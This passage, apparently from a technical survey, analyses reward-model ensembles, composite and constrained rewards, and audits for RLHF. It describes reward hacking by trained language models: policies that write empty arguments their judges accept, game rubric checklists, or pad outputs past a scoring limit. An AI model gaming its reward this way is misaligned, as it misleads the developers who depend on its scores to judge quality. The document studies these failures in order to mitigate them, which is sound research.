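On the Reddit task, a policy trained with an averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single model. Scores from a separate reward model used to monitor quality still rose and then fell, but averaging more models (up to ten) raised the peak and delayed the decline. Averaging parameters also seemed to reduce the effect of wrong labels more than averaging scores did, because each model memorizes wrong labels differently.

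The method works only if the models have the same pretraining, the kind of similarity that limited the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues. Most collections of ready-made classifiers have different architectures, so the method is unsuitable for them. The language model that judged the 79.4% result had also labeled the training data, so it couldn't penalize errors that came from its own preferences.

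In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with several specialized parts and then merged the parts into one ordinary model. A small policy trained against the merged model with PPO generally reached higher gold scores than policies trained against ensembles of separately fine-tuned reward models or with Ramé and colleagues' method. Its gold score still declined after peaking, as with earlier methods, but stayed well above that of a policy trained against a standard reward model.

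### A mixed panel that failed together

Separately built models might fail together less often than five versions of T5. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran a difficult test of this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without using the correct answers in the reward. Instead, the reward was the log-probability that a language model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether each solution was correct.

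When the policy judged its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost as high as with a reward based on the true answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write empty, repetitive arguments that the judge tended to accept.

The next experiment averaged the judgments of the policy itself and three frozen models, one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but the late collapse came back. The policy had learned a style of false argument that most of the judges accepted, even though they had different developers and pretraining. This is the clearest evidence that a mixed panel can fail under reinforcement learning, because true quality was measured against exact answers rather than by another model.

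It is also a severe test. The loss function Rentschler and Roberts give has no KL penalty, training continued long after accuracy had stopped improving, and one of the four judges was the policy itself, which changed during training. All four judges answered the same question in the same format, so a general tendency to say yes could affect all of them. Four classifiers trained for different purposes might not share that tendency.

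A small amount of outside information helped more than the extra judges. When the judge saw the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With only 1%, it declined slightly but didn't collapse. Correct answers directly affected the reward on only a few problems, but that was apparently enough to stop the policy from adopting false arguments as a general strategy.

### What more members can and cannot fix

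Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain both the successes and the failures mathematically. They treat reward models as random draws from the models a training procedure could produce. Each model scores replies somewhat differently, and r̄ is a reply's average score over all possible models. As the number n of models in an ensemble grows, the ensemble's mean score approaches r̄, and the typical gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

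They prove that the quality of the resulting policy converges at the same rate. The proof uses a bound on how much the quality of two optimal policies can differ:

difference in quality ≤ C · (standard deviation of true quality) · (typical distance between the two rewards)

If r̄ equals the true quality, the policy approaches the best possible one for the chosen KL penalty. But any error that all the models share is also in r̄, so the policy then approaches the optimum for the wrong reward. In either case, halving the part of the bound that depends on n requires four times as many models.

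A developer can't use the theorem to determine how many models are enough. C can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With M = 1 and β = 0.2, that is about 110,000. Ready-made classifiers also aren't random draws from one procedure, so adding a fifth won't necessarily bring the average closer to any particular limit.

In Afrin and Shihab's best-of-32 test on school mathematics problems, the average of five judges selected slightly more correct answers than single judges did. It also overrated the answers it selected less than single judges overrated theirs. The overstatement was 0.107 smaller on the study's standardized scale, with a 95% interval from 0.080 to 0.139. The comparisons used the same problems and drafts for every panel and averaged over all choices of single judge, so differences between the judges don't explain the result.

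An earlier experiment in the same paper compared one reward model with four from three model families, using a separate reward model to measure quality. The four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. The table shows the results for two small policies. The shortfall is the difference in quality between the best available draft and the selected one.

| Policy | Overstatement, one → four | Shortfall, one → four |
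|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 → 0.80 | 1.80 → 1.62 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 1.27 → 0.69 | 1.72 → 1.45 |

The overstatement fell by 33% and 46%, but the shortfall fell by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can therefore make the winning score much more realistic without choosing much better replies. The table includes only one panel of each size, so part of the difference may come from which models each panel contained.

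### Do ensembles prevent failure or only delay it?

The case for ensembles is that averaging reliably reduces errors the members don't share, and that these errors do real damage. Ensembles gave some benefit in every experiment described above that compared replies or policies, even when the members had the same pretraining. The benefit increased in some of the more demanding settings, such as best-of-K selection with many drafts or training with noisy labels. A developer who selects among 16 drafts, or stops training early, may never reach the point where shared errors dominate.

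The argument against ensembles is that optimization can still exploit the errors they don't remove. Averaging reduces the reward from exploiting any one member's errors, so the errors that all members share become relatively more rewarding. Ramé and colleagues postponed the decline, and Rentschler and Roberts saw it return with four judges. If training continues long enough and the policy can find a kind of reply that every member overrates, adding similar members won't prevent failure.

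How favorable the results look also seems to depend on who judged the quality.

| Experiment | How the members differed | Measure of quality | Result with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Fine-tuning seed | The model that labeled their training data | Almost no overoptimization, with a small KL penalty for PPO |
| Ramé and colleagues | Fine-tuning settings and data order | For win rates, the model that labeled their training data | Better policy, later decline |
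| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining seed | A larger model trained on the same data, and PaLM 2 | Better replies, but five changes remained |
| Afrin and Shihab | Several reward models | Exact answers | 2.8 points more correct selections |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Developer and pretraining | Exact answers | Collapse after long training |

The two most favorable results come from experiments in which the ensemble and the measure of quality shared a source of labels. The experiments also differ in task, model size and strength of optimization, so the table doesn't prove that the shared labels explain the results. But the study by Eisenstein and colleagues gives this explanation some support, because PaLM 2, the evaluator less closely related to the ensemble, found more failures.

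The disagreement is therefore mostly about the conditions under which an ensemble is used. An ensemble should prevent failure when its members' errors come from random differences in training, when the KL penalty or a limited number of drafts keeps the policy near familiar text, and when the members don't all misclassify the same common kind of reply. It will probably only delay failure when the members learned from the same biased labels or share another weakness, and training continues until the policy exploits it. A delay is still useful if the developer has an anchor that shows when to stop. Without one, an ensemble may make the problem harder to notice, because the reward rises smoothly and the members' scores agree.

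### What carries over to composite rewards

The selection bound applies to a composite reward if v describes the error of the total score. Adding components doesn't average away their errors. With three components whose errors each have variance 1, the bound for best-of-16 selection is 4.08 if the errors are uncorrelated and 5.77 if each pair has correlation 0.5, compared with 2.35 for one component.

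Total quality also varies more when it includes three properties. If the three true qualities are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, half of the winner's lead in score is still error when the errors are uncorrelated, just as with a single judge. With an error correlation of 0.5, the share rises to two thirds. An ensemble of three judges with uncorrelated errors would reduce it to a quarter.

Different components can limit each other's side effects, which members of an ensemble can't do if they all reward the same flaw. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, training for summary quality made summaries too long, while training for factual consistency made them too short. A reward that combined both might produce summaries of a reasonable length, though they didn't test this, and the content could still be wrong. Rentschler and Roberts combined a question about correctness with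 one about length, and their policy's solutions became almost half as long without a significant loss of accuracy. But they gave the judge an exact character count, so the length component had little room for error.

Their last experiment shows that adding a component to the reward can also reduce accuracy. They trained a model to answer questions about a text, with a reward for matching the known answer, and then added a judge's assessment of whether the text supported the answer. On a separate test in which the text contradicts common knowledge, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4%. But average accuracy on the eight datasets used for training fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. On one of them, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, it fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

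The closest evidence on how a policy exploits a composite reward comes from training with checklists. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and a single language model judged which ones an answer met. The reward therefore had many components, all scored by the same model.

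One experiment compared a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three models from different companies, all more capable than the scorers, judged whether the policy deserved credit for the criteria it had newly been marked as meeting. With the weak scorer, the share of these criteria for which all three rejected the credit rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger scorer, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak scorer improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

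The two scorers made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied what the criterion required it to state, and when it covered the right topic without making the required point. This suggests that a better scorer may have smaller blind spots of the same kind, though it doesn't prove that both scorers were wrong about the same answers.

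The stronger scorer also did not make up for what the checklists left out. Judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who rated the answers as a whole preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to the checklists, which mostly reward an answer for including things and so encourage long answers with many claims.

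## Using caps and constraints instead of a fixed sum

A weighted sum rewards raising a score no matter how high it already is. In the customer-support example, raising politeness from 0.85 to 0.97 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.40 to 0.52, although the first change may add nothing but flattery. The company could instead set a target for each score and stop rewarding the policy for going beyond it. To do this, it has to keep the scores separate during training, as in multi-objective reinforcement learning.

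### Vectors of rewards and the Pareto front

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each reply receives a vector of rewards, with one number per property, and a policy's value is the vector of its average scores. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give five objections to adding the numbers up in advance:

- Developers adjust the sum until the behavior looks acceptable, so they never see the better policies that other sums might have produced.
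- Engineers have to guess how new weights will change behavior, and they end up making trade-offs that other people should decide.
- A total hides the reasons for a choice. If a robot breaks a vase, the total might show only that swerving was worth 3.451 points less. Separate values could show that swerving raised the risk of hitting the family dog by 0.5%.
- Some preferences do not fit any sum.
- When preferences change, a policy trained on one sum needs retraining.

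They illustrate the first objection with a clutch controller. One team trained it on a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several formulas for combining speed and torque loss, and some produced better controllers than the original.

One policy dominates another if its average is at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. Moving along the front always trades some of one property for some of another.

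### What a weighted sum can miss

Suppose the customer-support policy can answer in three styles.

| Style | Supported | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Bare facts | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Pure courtesy | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Balanced | 0.60 | 0.60 |

No style dominates another. With a weight of w on support and 1 − w on politeness, bare facts earn 0.30 + 0.65w and pure courtesy earns 0.95 − 0.65w. The larger of these is always at least 0.625, but the balanced style earns 0.60 whatever the weights, so no weighted sum selects the balanced style. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) shows the same effect on an artificial problem whose Pareto front has this shape, where 100 runs with weighted sums found only the extreme solutions.

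A policy that chooses at random between bare facts and pure courtesy, giving each half the time, averages 0.625 on both properties and dominates the balanced style. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may choose at random, but can miss some when policies must be deterministic.

Language models choose at random, so in theory they can reach any trade-off, but the theorem covers only averages over many replies. Each customer gets just one reply, so half would get a curt answer and half a polite reply that doesn't answer the question. This is a good reason to set requirements for single replies as well as for averages.

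Weights also give poor control over the result. In another example from Qiu and colleagues, one option scores 0.2 and 0.8 on two properties and the other scores 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, every mixture of the two earns the same total, and with any other weights one of the pure options wins. No weights pick out a particular mixture. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

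max over i of λ_i · (best achievable score i − score i)

Here λ_i is the weight on property i. Their version also adds a tiny constant to the best achievable score. In the table, the best achievable score is 0.95 for both properties, so the largest unweighted shortfall is 0.65 for each extreme style and 0.35 for the balanced one. When applied to single replies with equal weights, the rule selects the balanced style. It works like taking the minimum score, except that it measures each score from the best achievable level. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for multi-objective methods, reports that a smoothed version of the rule works better on fronts of this shape than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when the front also has gaps.

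### When a simplified reward can be hacked

Choosing a better formula doesn't help if the reward leaves out a property or gives it the wrong importance. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when such a reward is safe to optimize. Let J_true(π) be a policy's average true reward and J_proxy(π) its average under the reward the developer actually uses. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

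J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because any set of rooms that earns more than another is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms together.

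Wrong weights have similar effects. Rewarding all three rooms equally is safe if the kitchen is worth 2 and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5. It is unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together earn more reward than the kitchen but are worth only 2.5.

These results assume that the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can choose rooms at random, the proxy that omits only the kitchen becomes hackable. Suppose the robot cleans just the attic every day. It earns 1 a day, and the work is worth 1. If it instead cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, it earns 0.9 a day on average, but the work is worth 1.9. The proxy therefore gives the worse policy a higher reward.

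Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If the developer can adjust a policy's probabilities freely, even within a small range, a proxy that scores some policies differently from others is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This holds even among policies that already score close to the maximum. A language model's word probabilities are adjustable, so the theorem applies to language models as long as replies have a maximum length.

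For the customer-support company, the theorem means that some change to the policy would raise the reward but make the replies worse. This holds if the reward omits usefulness, or if it includes every property but weights politeness at 1 when customers would weight it at 0.5. The policy only needs to be able to vary the properties separately.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a change. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts policies that earn little reward but do great good, and training is unlikely to discover those. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that only a rescaled copy of the true reward passes the test, and argues that reward hacking should be defined as occurring only when the true reward falls below some threshold.

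Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to restrict either the set of policies or the amount of optimization. Caps restrict optimization separately for each score.

### Proxy points in a composite reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran what they believe was the first study of overoptimization in composite rewards. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, using a reward that combined a METEOR score with an intent score. METEOR is an existing formula that measures how closely the words match the line a person wrote, allowing for synonyms. For the intent score, a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier sorts lines by intent, such as informing or asking, and GPT-2 gets 1 point if its line has the same intent as the human line and 0 if it doesn't. The study is small, but its reward is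 much closer to one built from ready-made parts than those in most work on ensembles.

They trained policies on one score at a time, without a KL penalty, to find where each score stops being useful. For both scores, measured quality rose at first and then fell. They call the score value at which quality starts to fall the proxy point.

Quality was measured as the average of six other automatic metrics. Three compare the words with the same human line that METEOR uses, so they may share some of its errors. The other three measure variety and length. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics so that quality would rise and then fall as each score increased, and did not try to model human preferences. The study can therefore test ways of handling overoptimization, but it gives no evidence about how common overoptimization is.

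Next, they fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores together. Its highest point was at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, and later policies did better when trained toward the joint pair. A made-up formula shows why the two can differ. Let a and b be the amounts by which training has raised the two scores, and suppose

quality = a − a²/2 + b − b²/2 − ab/2

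The last term stands for a flaw that both scores encourage, such as excessive length. If b stays at 0, quality peaks at 0.5 when a = 1, and the same is true with the scores reversed. If training raises both scores to 1, quality is still only 0.5, the same as when only one is raised. Quality is highest at a = b = 2/3, where it is 0.67. When two scores encourage the same flaw, both targets need to be lower than the ones found by testing each score separately.

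Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference in their experiment to the correlation between the scores. But they studied only one pair of scores, so they couldn't check whether a stronger correlation moves the joint peak further. Also, every run used to fit the surface had trained on a single score, so the fitted curve interpolates the region between the two kinds of run.

### Training toward a target

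The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding every average score at its target:

minimize KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to V_i = θ_i for every score i

V_i is the policy's average on score i and θ_i is the target. To solve this, the method gives each score a Lagrange multiplier ξ_i, an adjustable weight that depends on how far the score is from its target. The policy is trained to maximize

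L = −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ ξ_i · (V_i − θ_i)

while the multipliers move in the direction that lowers L. With N scores, each round of training has five steps:

1. Sample replies from the current policy and compute every score, along with the KL reward −log(π/π_ref).
2. Estimate a separate advantage A_i for each score, and A_0 for the KL reward.
3. Convert each multiplier to a weight w_i = tanh(ξ_i), which lies between −1 and 1, and combine the advantages: A = (N − Σ w_i) · A_0 + Σ w_i · A_i.
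4. Update the policy with PPO, using A.
5. Update each multiplier: ξ_i ← ξ_i + η · (θ_i − V_i), where η is a step size. (The full update includes another factor, which comes from the tanh.)

Suppose the target for politeness is 0.85, the batch averages 0.95, the multiplier ξ is 0.06 and η is 1. The multiplier falls by 0.10 to −0.04. Politeness now has a negative weight, so the policy loses reward for being more polite until the average comes back down.

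At every step, the policy still trains on a weighted sum. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes constrained methods in general as algebraically identical to a weighted sum with weights tuned during training. These weights depend on a target the developer chose using an outside measure of quality, whereas saturation-based weights shift toward any score with room to rise.

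### Which versions beat the fixed sum

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five objectives. The METEOR target was 0.23 and the intent target 0.48.

| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximize a fixed weighted sum, with a limit on KL divergence | Worse than the last two |
| Minimize the weighted squared distance from the targets | Worse than the last two |
| Maximize the weighted sum, with no score above its target | Unstable, and worse than the last two |
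| Stay close to the starting model, with each score at or above its target | Better than the fixed sum |
| Stay close to the starting model, with each score exactly at its target | Slightly better still by the end |

The comparison was fair in tuning effort, since the fixed sum used the best weights from ten trial runs and finding the proxy points also took ten runs. When training lasted three times as long, the exact-target version was also more stable than the fixed sum.

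The third objective is the most literal cap, and it kept both scores below their targets as intended. But it rewards the policy for raising the same scores it caps, and its weights oscillated during training. The fourth objective, which sets only lower limits, let the intent score drift above its proxy point.

The targets have to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but leveled off lower. With targets 10% too high, the policy kept optimizing the two scores past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered.

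To avoid trial runs, they also tried using a search method called Nelder–Mead to adjust the targets during a single run, based on measured quality. It worked well and saved a lot of computation. However, good pairs of targets lay in a small region, so the search may have started close to one by luck.

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version depends on access to the true measure of quality. Checking quality takes almost no effort with six automatic metrics, but a company would have to pause training periodically and ask people to rate replies. It would also need more ratings for each additional score.

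### Does a cap keep quality steady?

A cap on the score can preserve quality only if policies with the same average score are about equally good. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that they may not be. They retested the capped method on a 7-billion-parameter model with single reward models instead of a composite reward, and measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model. The method kept the score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change, so the policy was evidently still changing what it wrote in ways that didn't show up in the capped score.

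Dai and colleagues attribute the reward model's errors to replies unlike its training data. They trained a model to predict which words could come next in that data. They then paired the policy's replies with the starting model's and checked how often the reward model and the gold model preferred the same reply. The two agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the replies contained only words that the data supported, but on only 58.10% when the replies contained unsupported words, which is not far above chance.

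The paper's method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported words, and it reached the highest gold scores in the paper's comparison. It assumes the reward model is accurate on familiar text, so it wouldn't correct an error learned from the labels. It also requires the reward model's training data, which the makers of a ready-made classifier may not have published.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether scoring several attributes helps when the reward models have learned from different prompts than the policy. They averaged the scores of an ordinary reward model with those of a second model that rates attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. With PPO, the gold score rose steadily along with the reward. In best-of-K selection, however, the combination did worse than an ordinary reward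 model alone. They attribute this to the weakness of the second model.

Training both kinds of score on top of one shared model gave the best results. This made each score more accurate, but it also meant that both derived from the same model. The experiment used plain averages, not caps, so it is only indirect evidence that holding an inaccurate component at a target can do harm in constrained training.

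A single target for all prompts may also be too crude. A customer whose kettle has caught fire should get a more sympathetic reply than one who asks about opening hours, but an average target is the same for both. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, gives each prompt its own upper bound on the reward.

### Will the training settle?

The swinging weights in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments have a mathematical explanation. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate it with a simple game in which x tries to raise the product xy and y tries to lower it. In its simplest form, with a step size α, the updates are

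x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx

The solution is x = y = 0. But each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α², so the pair circles the solution and moves slowly outward. In constrained training, the policy corresponds to x and the multipliers to y. Standard methods guarantee only that the average over all training steps approaches the solution, but developers normally deploy the model from the last step.

Their remedy is to predict the next update for both the policy and the multipliers, and then make the actual update using the prediction. They prove that the last step then approaches the solution under three assumptions:

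- some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare;
- the scores are bounded;
- the starting model gives every possible reply a probability above zero.

For a neural network, which can't represent every possible policy, the proof shows only that training ends up near the solution. The constraints also apply to the average scores of learned reward models, so the theorem guarantees that those averages will meet their targets but doesn't guarantee good replies.

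### Staying where the classifiers are reliable

Chemists who design drugs with generative models have a similar problem, and some of them limit the outputs instead of the scores. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, used three predictors trained on separate datasets. One predicts how strongly a molecule blocks EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. The others predict how long the molecule lasts in the body and how easily it crosses membranes. The reward is

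- the weighted geometric mean of the three predictions, each rescaled to measure how desirable it is, if the molecule is similar enough to every predictor's training data;
- 0 otherwise.

To measure similarity, they find the closest training molecule and calculate the share of the two molecules' combined structural features that both have. Each predictor has its own threshold. If the thresholds are too high, possibly no molecule meets all three, and if they are too low, they offer no protection. The program DyRAMO searches for a good compromise by repeatedly choosing thresholds, running the generator and evaluating the results. It chose 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability.

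Without the thresholds, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With them, the generator produced molecules containing a structure typical of such drugs. When the researchers removed approved drugs from the training data, it still generated one of them, gefitinib. This is good evidence that the restriction works, because gefitinib's effect doesn't depend on the predictors' output.

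The method becomes harder to use as the number of properties grows. With 13 properties, most of the thresholds DyRAMO set were low. Similarity also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since a small change in structure can drastically alter a molecule's activity, which chemists call an activity cliff.

Another weakness of the main experiments was that the similarity check described molecules by the same list of structural features that all three predictors used. If that list omits an important difference, neither the predictors nor the check can detect it. Yoshizawa and colleagues also got good results with a similarity measure based on three-dimensional structure, which should reduce this risk.

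### The customer-support replies under constraints

Suppose the company requires scores of at least 0.95 for non-toxicity, 0.90 for support and 0.80 for politeness, and gives no credit for exceeding them. The useful, empty and rude replies about the kettle all pass, so they earn the same reward. This is better than the original sum, which ranked the useful reply last, but it still doesn't train the policy to favor that reply.

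Stricter requirements hardly help. The empty reply scores higher than the useful one, so it passes any minimum that the useful one passes. A minimum of 0.97 for non-toxicity would exclude the rude reply, but like the toxicity weight of 3, it would rely on a tiny difference between two scores.

Targets for average scores have a different weakness. In an example with only a politeness score, the starting policy writes three kinds of reply: useful ones that score 0.85, curt ones that score 0.40, and formal insults that score 0.88. Under a constraint, the ideal policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(λ · score/β), where λ is the multiplier that brings the average score to its target. The table shows the share of each kind of reply when the target is 0.80.

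| | Useful | Curt | Formal insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Politeness as the reward, no target, β = 0.01 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Average politeness held at 0.80 | 87% | 11% | 1.7% |
| Same target, but insults correctly scored at 0.10 | 89% | 11% | 0.1% |

Holding the average at 0.80 limits insults to 1.7% of replies, compared with a quarter under a weak KL penalty and no target. But insults are still more common than they were at the start, even though the constraint was supposed to make the policy more polite. An accurate classifier would have made them about ten times rarer. The company would see an average of exactly 0.80 with either classifier.

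Using politeness as the reward with no target and β = 0.27 would produce the same policy. In this example, the constraint is a way to find a safer strength for the KL penalty, and it doesn't change which replies the classifier overrates.

A policy can also meet an average target with a mixture of bad replies. Suppose the company sees that the useful reply scores 0.93 for support and the empty one 0.99, so it holds the average at 0.93 to discourage empty replies. A policy that writes only empty replies would miss this target, but one that writes empty replies about 92% of the time and false claims that score 0.20 the other 8% would meet it. The KL penalty makes this mixture unlikely if the starting model rarely writes either kind of reply, but the constraint doesn't rule it out.

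*CoRe* (2026), a paper on rewriting search queries for a video service, describes a case in which a length limit hid a fault. The reward model scored each rewritten query only up to a maximum length. The policy learned to add phrases covering several possible meanings, which scored slightly higher because they matched more words. More and more queries ran past the limit, but the reward did not reflect this because the model never scored the extra text.

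Restricting the policy to text that resembles the classifiers' training data would address the rude reply more directly, since contempt in formal language was rare in that data. But a strict similarity check would also reject the useful reply, because none of the three classifiers was trained on anything like customer support. The company would first need classifiers trained on text closer to its own.

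Even then, a few words can make a reply insulting. "The return period is 30 days, as any customer can see in the policy" is a little stiff but acceptable. A similarity check that accepts it would probably also accept a version that says "any customer capable of reading the policy".

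## Auditing the reward before and during training

An audit compares the classifiers' scores with an anchor, using replies like those that training will reward. A classifier's published test results can't replace this comparison. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with how well the resulting policies perform. Style may be part of the reason. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models did little better than chance when they could not use style to identify the better reply.

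For testing reward models, Kim, Kang and colleagues recommend pairs of good and bad replies that differ in little besides correctness, with many replies of each kind from a variety of models. Ready-made classifiers have a further problem because their test sets often consist of reader comments or news summaries instead of replies to users.

### Sampling and labeling before training

The customer-support company could carry out the audit in four steps:

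1. Collect a few hundred typical prompts and sample replies at several levels of optimization: ordinary drafts from the starting policy, the best of 16 drafts, the best of 100, and replies from a short trial run with a weak KL penalty.
2. Mix the replies, hide their scores, and ask reviewers to rate each one for toxicity, support and politeness, and to say whether it answers the customer's question.
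3. At each level, calculate every classifier's average error, the correlations between the classifiers' errors, and the share of rude replies that both the toxicity detector and the politeness classifier accept.
4. Read the replies that the reward overrates most and sort them by the kind of mistake.

Errors can look very different from one level to the next. In the earlier example, 1 in 100 ordinary drafts was a formal insult, which was always selected over other drafts. Suppose the toxicity detector and the politeness classifier both score these insults 0.5 too high, and their other errors are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

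| Replies | Formal insults | Average error | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drafts | 1% | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Best of 16 | 15% | 0.075 | 0.76 |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 0.32 | 0.85 |

Neither classifier has changed, but an audit of ordinary drafts would make their errors look nearly independent. The correlation would also be misleading if 99% of the replies were insults. It would fall back to 0.20, because an error that is almost always present hardly varies. The average error would then be about 0.5, so the company needs to check both the correlation and the average error.

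Labeling selected replies also makes better use of the reviewers' time. A sample of 200 ordinary drafts contains two insults on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. A sample of 200 best-of-16 replies contains about 30, enough to estimate the share of insults at between 11% and 21%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing any correction to a reward on at least two starting policies. That makes sense here too, because another policy may make different mistakes. The company should also set aside some labeled replies for checking the result, because it can't check with the same labels it used to calibrate a classifier or fit a weight.

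### Noise in the anchor

The classifiers' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share, so the audit depends on the anchor, which can also be wrong. If a reviewer rates a reply 0.2 too low, every classifier appears to have overrated it by an extra 0.2. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that random noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error shared by all the classifiers.

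Let the reviewer's rating be q + η, where q is the true quality and η is the reviewer's error. A classifier with error e_j then appears to have error e_j − η. If η has variance τ² and is unrelated to the classifiers' errors, it adds τ² to the variance of every apparent error and to the covariance of every pair. Suppose four classifiers have uncorrelated errors with a variance of 0.04, and the reviewer's errors have the same variance. The classifiers' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.5, so the company will think it has the equivalent of 1.6 independent classifiers when it has four.

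A second anchor can remove this effect. The auditor measures one classifier's error with the first anchor and the other's with the second, then averages the product:

E[(e_j − η₁)(e_k − η₂)] = E[e_j e_k] − E[e_j η₂] − E[η₁ e_k] + E[η₁η₂]

If the anchors' errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the classifiers' errors, the last three terms are zero, leaving the true covariance. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the average of four judges had a true error variance of 0.625. As they increased the noise, the one-anchor estimate rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

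The method fails when the anchors share the classifiers' blind spot, because subtracting either anchor removes the common error and the audit then shows no shared error. This would happen if two reviewers both overlooked contempt in formal language. For claims about return periods, the company could use a human rating and an exact comparison with the order database, which are unlikely to fail in the same way. Politeness has no exact test, so the best choice may be reviewers with different backgrounds who work separately.

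Two language models are a doubtful choice of anchors. Afrin and Shihab compared reward models based on Llama and Mistral. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank replies in opposite orders.

### The cost of a guarantee

Even with suitable anchors, proving that the combined error is small takes a great many labels. Afrin and Shihab estimate the error variance from pairs of replies to the same prompt, so that any general leniency toward that prompt cancels. They then add a margin for sampling error:

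upper limit on variance = estimate + C₁C₂ · √(log(1/δ) / (2m))

Here m is the number of pairs, C₁ and C₂ are the largest differences that the score and anchor ranges allow, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. In their test on mathematics problems, C₁ and C₂ were both 2, δ was 0.025 and m was 80, which gave a margin of 0.61. The median estimate was only 0.017. They calculated limits for 855 combinations of panel, aggregation rule and number of drafts, and none was more informative than the range of the scores.

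The margin shrinks with the square root of m, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 replies. At the $1.65 per question that Wu and colleagues paid for human feedback, rating each reply once would cost $330,000.

With very few assumptions about the errors, a few hundred labels can reveal a large blind spot but can't rule out a small one. If reviewers find no insults in 200 ordinary drafts, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, and best-of-16 selection would then return an insult for up to 21% of prompts. This is another reason to label the selected replies directly.

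### Changing the style but not the content

Edited replies can expose some errors without new human ratings. Afrin and Shihab describe a method by Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) that makes controlled changes to outputs to separate a score's sensitivity to exploitable features from its response to better content. The company could apply this method to the useful reply about the kettle.

| Change to the reply | Support score should | Politeness score should |
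|---|---|---|
| Replace 30 days with 60 days | fall | stay the same |
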